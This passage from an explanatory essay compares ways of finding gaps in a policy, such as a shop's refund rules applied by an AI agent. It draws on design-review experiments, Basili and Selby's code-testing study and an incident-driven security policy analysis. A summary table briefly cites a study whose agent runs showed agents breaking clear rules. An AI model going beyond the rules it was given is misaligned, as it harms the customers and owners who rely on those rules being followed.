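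These percentages probably overstate how well both kinds of review work. The conversations stated each decision explicitly, whereas people in real meetings change their minds and leave things half-said. Models from the same family prepared the materials and did most of the reviews, and one of the three models that judged whether a review had found a defect also came from that family. Farrag also tested 11 documents, each with a real defect that developers later corrected. The reviewer with only the document found four of the 11 defects, and the reviewer with a conversation found three. Those conversations contained no extra information, so the comparison can't show whether having one helps, but the results suggest that real defects are harder to find than planted ones.

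The conversation in this experiment records what people wanted, rather than cases as a log would. That is the information a textual reviewer most often lacks. If the shop's managers had agreed in a meeting to pay for recalled products and the writer had forgotten to include it, a reviewer would see the omission at once from the minutes. But the writer of the 30-day rule never thought of recalls. If nobody else at the meeting did either, the minutes would not help, and the reviewer would again have to rely on her own knowledge of what can happen to a kettle.

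### Finding code that isn't there

Programmers have a similar problem with code that somebody forgot to write. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested three ways of finding such faults. The experiment, which Basili and Selby (1987) later published in a journal, involved 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The four small programs they examined had 34 faults, and ten of these were faults of omission. Each person used all three methods, each on a different program:

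- In *code reading*, they worked out from the code what the program does and compared this with its specification, the description of what it should do.
- In *functional testing*, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing the code.
- In *structural testing*, they chose inputs from the code, aiming to run every statement at least once. They saw the specification only afterwards, when they checked the results.

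Code readers and functional testers both found more faults of omission than structural testers did, and did not differ significantly from each other. Among structural testers, 44 per cent found no faults of omission in the program they tested. One program should have plotted points with negative values but lacked the code to do so. A functional tester will enter negative values because the specification mentions them, but a structural tester, who chooses inputs to run every existing line, may never do so.

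Functional testers never saw the code and found omissions just as well as the readers did, so the result doesn't show that reading code is better than running it. Using a description of what the program should do to choose what to examine is what helped. A log of cases that the shop's rules allowed has the same weakness as structural testing, because the existing rules determine which cases it contains. Testing the refund policy with one on-time request and one late request would cover both outcomes of the 30-day rule without revealing anything about recalls. Basili and Selby found no correlation between how much of a program the testers ran and how many faults they found.

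For faults of all kinds, the professionals did best with code reading, although they had expected functional testing to be the most effective. People who ran the programs reported only about 70 per cent of the faults visible in their own results. A reviewer with a complete log may overlook evidence in the same way.

The programs were short, and ten omissions are too few to support fine distinctions. The experiment also covered only faults in the code and treated the specifications as correct, so it can't show how to find a fault in the specification, such as the missing recall exception.

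### Starting from an incident

Another approach is to use an event to choose which part of the policy to read. Oh, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping*, built a system that does this after a security breach. They tried it on the log of a simulated password-guessing attack, which showed a run of failed logins followed by a successful one.

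A language model, GPT-4o, identified the attack from this pattern and matched it to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The system then searched the organisation's security policy for clauses related to password guessing and compared them with a baseline policy of recommended practice. Among other gaps, it found that the policy allowed too many failed attempts before locking an account and didn't require people to change their passwords often enough. Each finding came with the log entries and policy clauses that supported it, so a person could check it.

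A reviewer needs the log to see that someone has tried to guess a password, and the policy text to see which clause made guessing easy. But someone could have found the same two gaps before the attack by comparing the policy with the baseline. The log mainly showed which clauses deserved attention first. Oh and colleagues tested one simulated incident and did not measure accuracy or compare the system with human reviewers, so the study shows only that such a system can work.

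The method finds only gaps that an event exposes, and security teams mostly investigate events that a policy failed to prevent. A successful attack leads to a review, but an employee who can't open a file she needs probably doesn't. If an organisation changes its policy only after attacks, it will keep making its rules stricter and seldom discover that one is already too strict. The shop would do the same if it reviewed its refund rules only after paying a fraudulent claim.

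A refusal can cause an incident too. Suppose the shop refuses a refund for a recalled kettle, and the handle later comes off, scalding the customer. The injury will appear in a hospital's records or a lawyer's letter, but the refund log will still contain only a routine refusal. If the shop hears about the injury, an investigator could trace it back to the 30-day rule.

### Which evidence to use first

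The four studies measured different things, so their figures can't rank the methods on one scale. They do show what reviewers found with each kind of evidence:

| Study | Evidence | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cao | Policy text | 17 loopholes |
| Cao | Agents' runs and an answer key | Five of the same 17, and agents that broke clear rules |
| Farrag | Design document | 62.4% of omitted decisions |
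| Farrag | Document and conversation | 94.8% of omitted decisions |
| Basili and Selby | Specification, with either the code or test runs | More faults of omission than tests chosen from the code |
| Oh and colleagues | Log of an attack, the policy and a baseline | Gaps related to that attack |

None of these studies compared different orders of work, but there are good reasons to start with purpose and text. The shop's reviewer should first collect whatever shows what the refund policy is for, such as minutes, emails and the owner's account. She can then read the rules, list the late customers whom the purpose gives no reason to refuse, and run any mechanical checks. If she opened the log first, she might concentrate on the clauses that logged cases involve, and she might not notice who is missing. If her list includes hospital patients and the log shows none, she should worry, knowing that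 the agent doesn't ask why a request is late.

Next she should read the code for the web form and the agent's tools, because it may settle questions that the policy leaves open. After that, she should search the log for each item on her list. Twelve refusals that mention a recall confirm that real customers have met that gap. If the agent paid some customers in the disputed days after delivery and refused others, the shop needs to choose a starting date. She should also look for payments and refusals that break clear rules, which she could not have found by reading the policy.

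Some items on her list won't appear in the log. She can write test cases for these and try them on the web form and the agent separately. If the right decision depends on what customers do after a refund, the shop will have to pay a few refunds at random and wait to see what those customers do.

After an accident or a serious complaint, it makes sense for the reviewer to start from the event, because it could happen again tomorrow. She should then reread the policy text and check who else would be refused under the same wording. A complaint about one recalled kettle could lead her to other recalled products, and then to customers who were late because their parcels arrived late.
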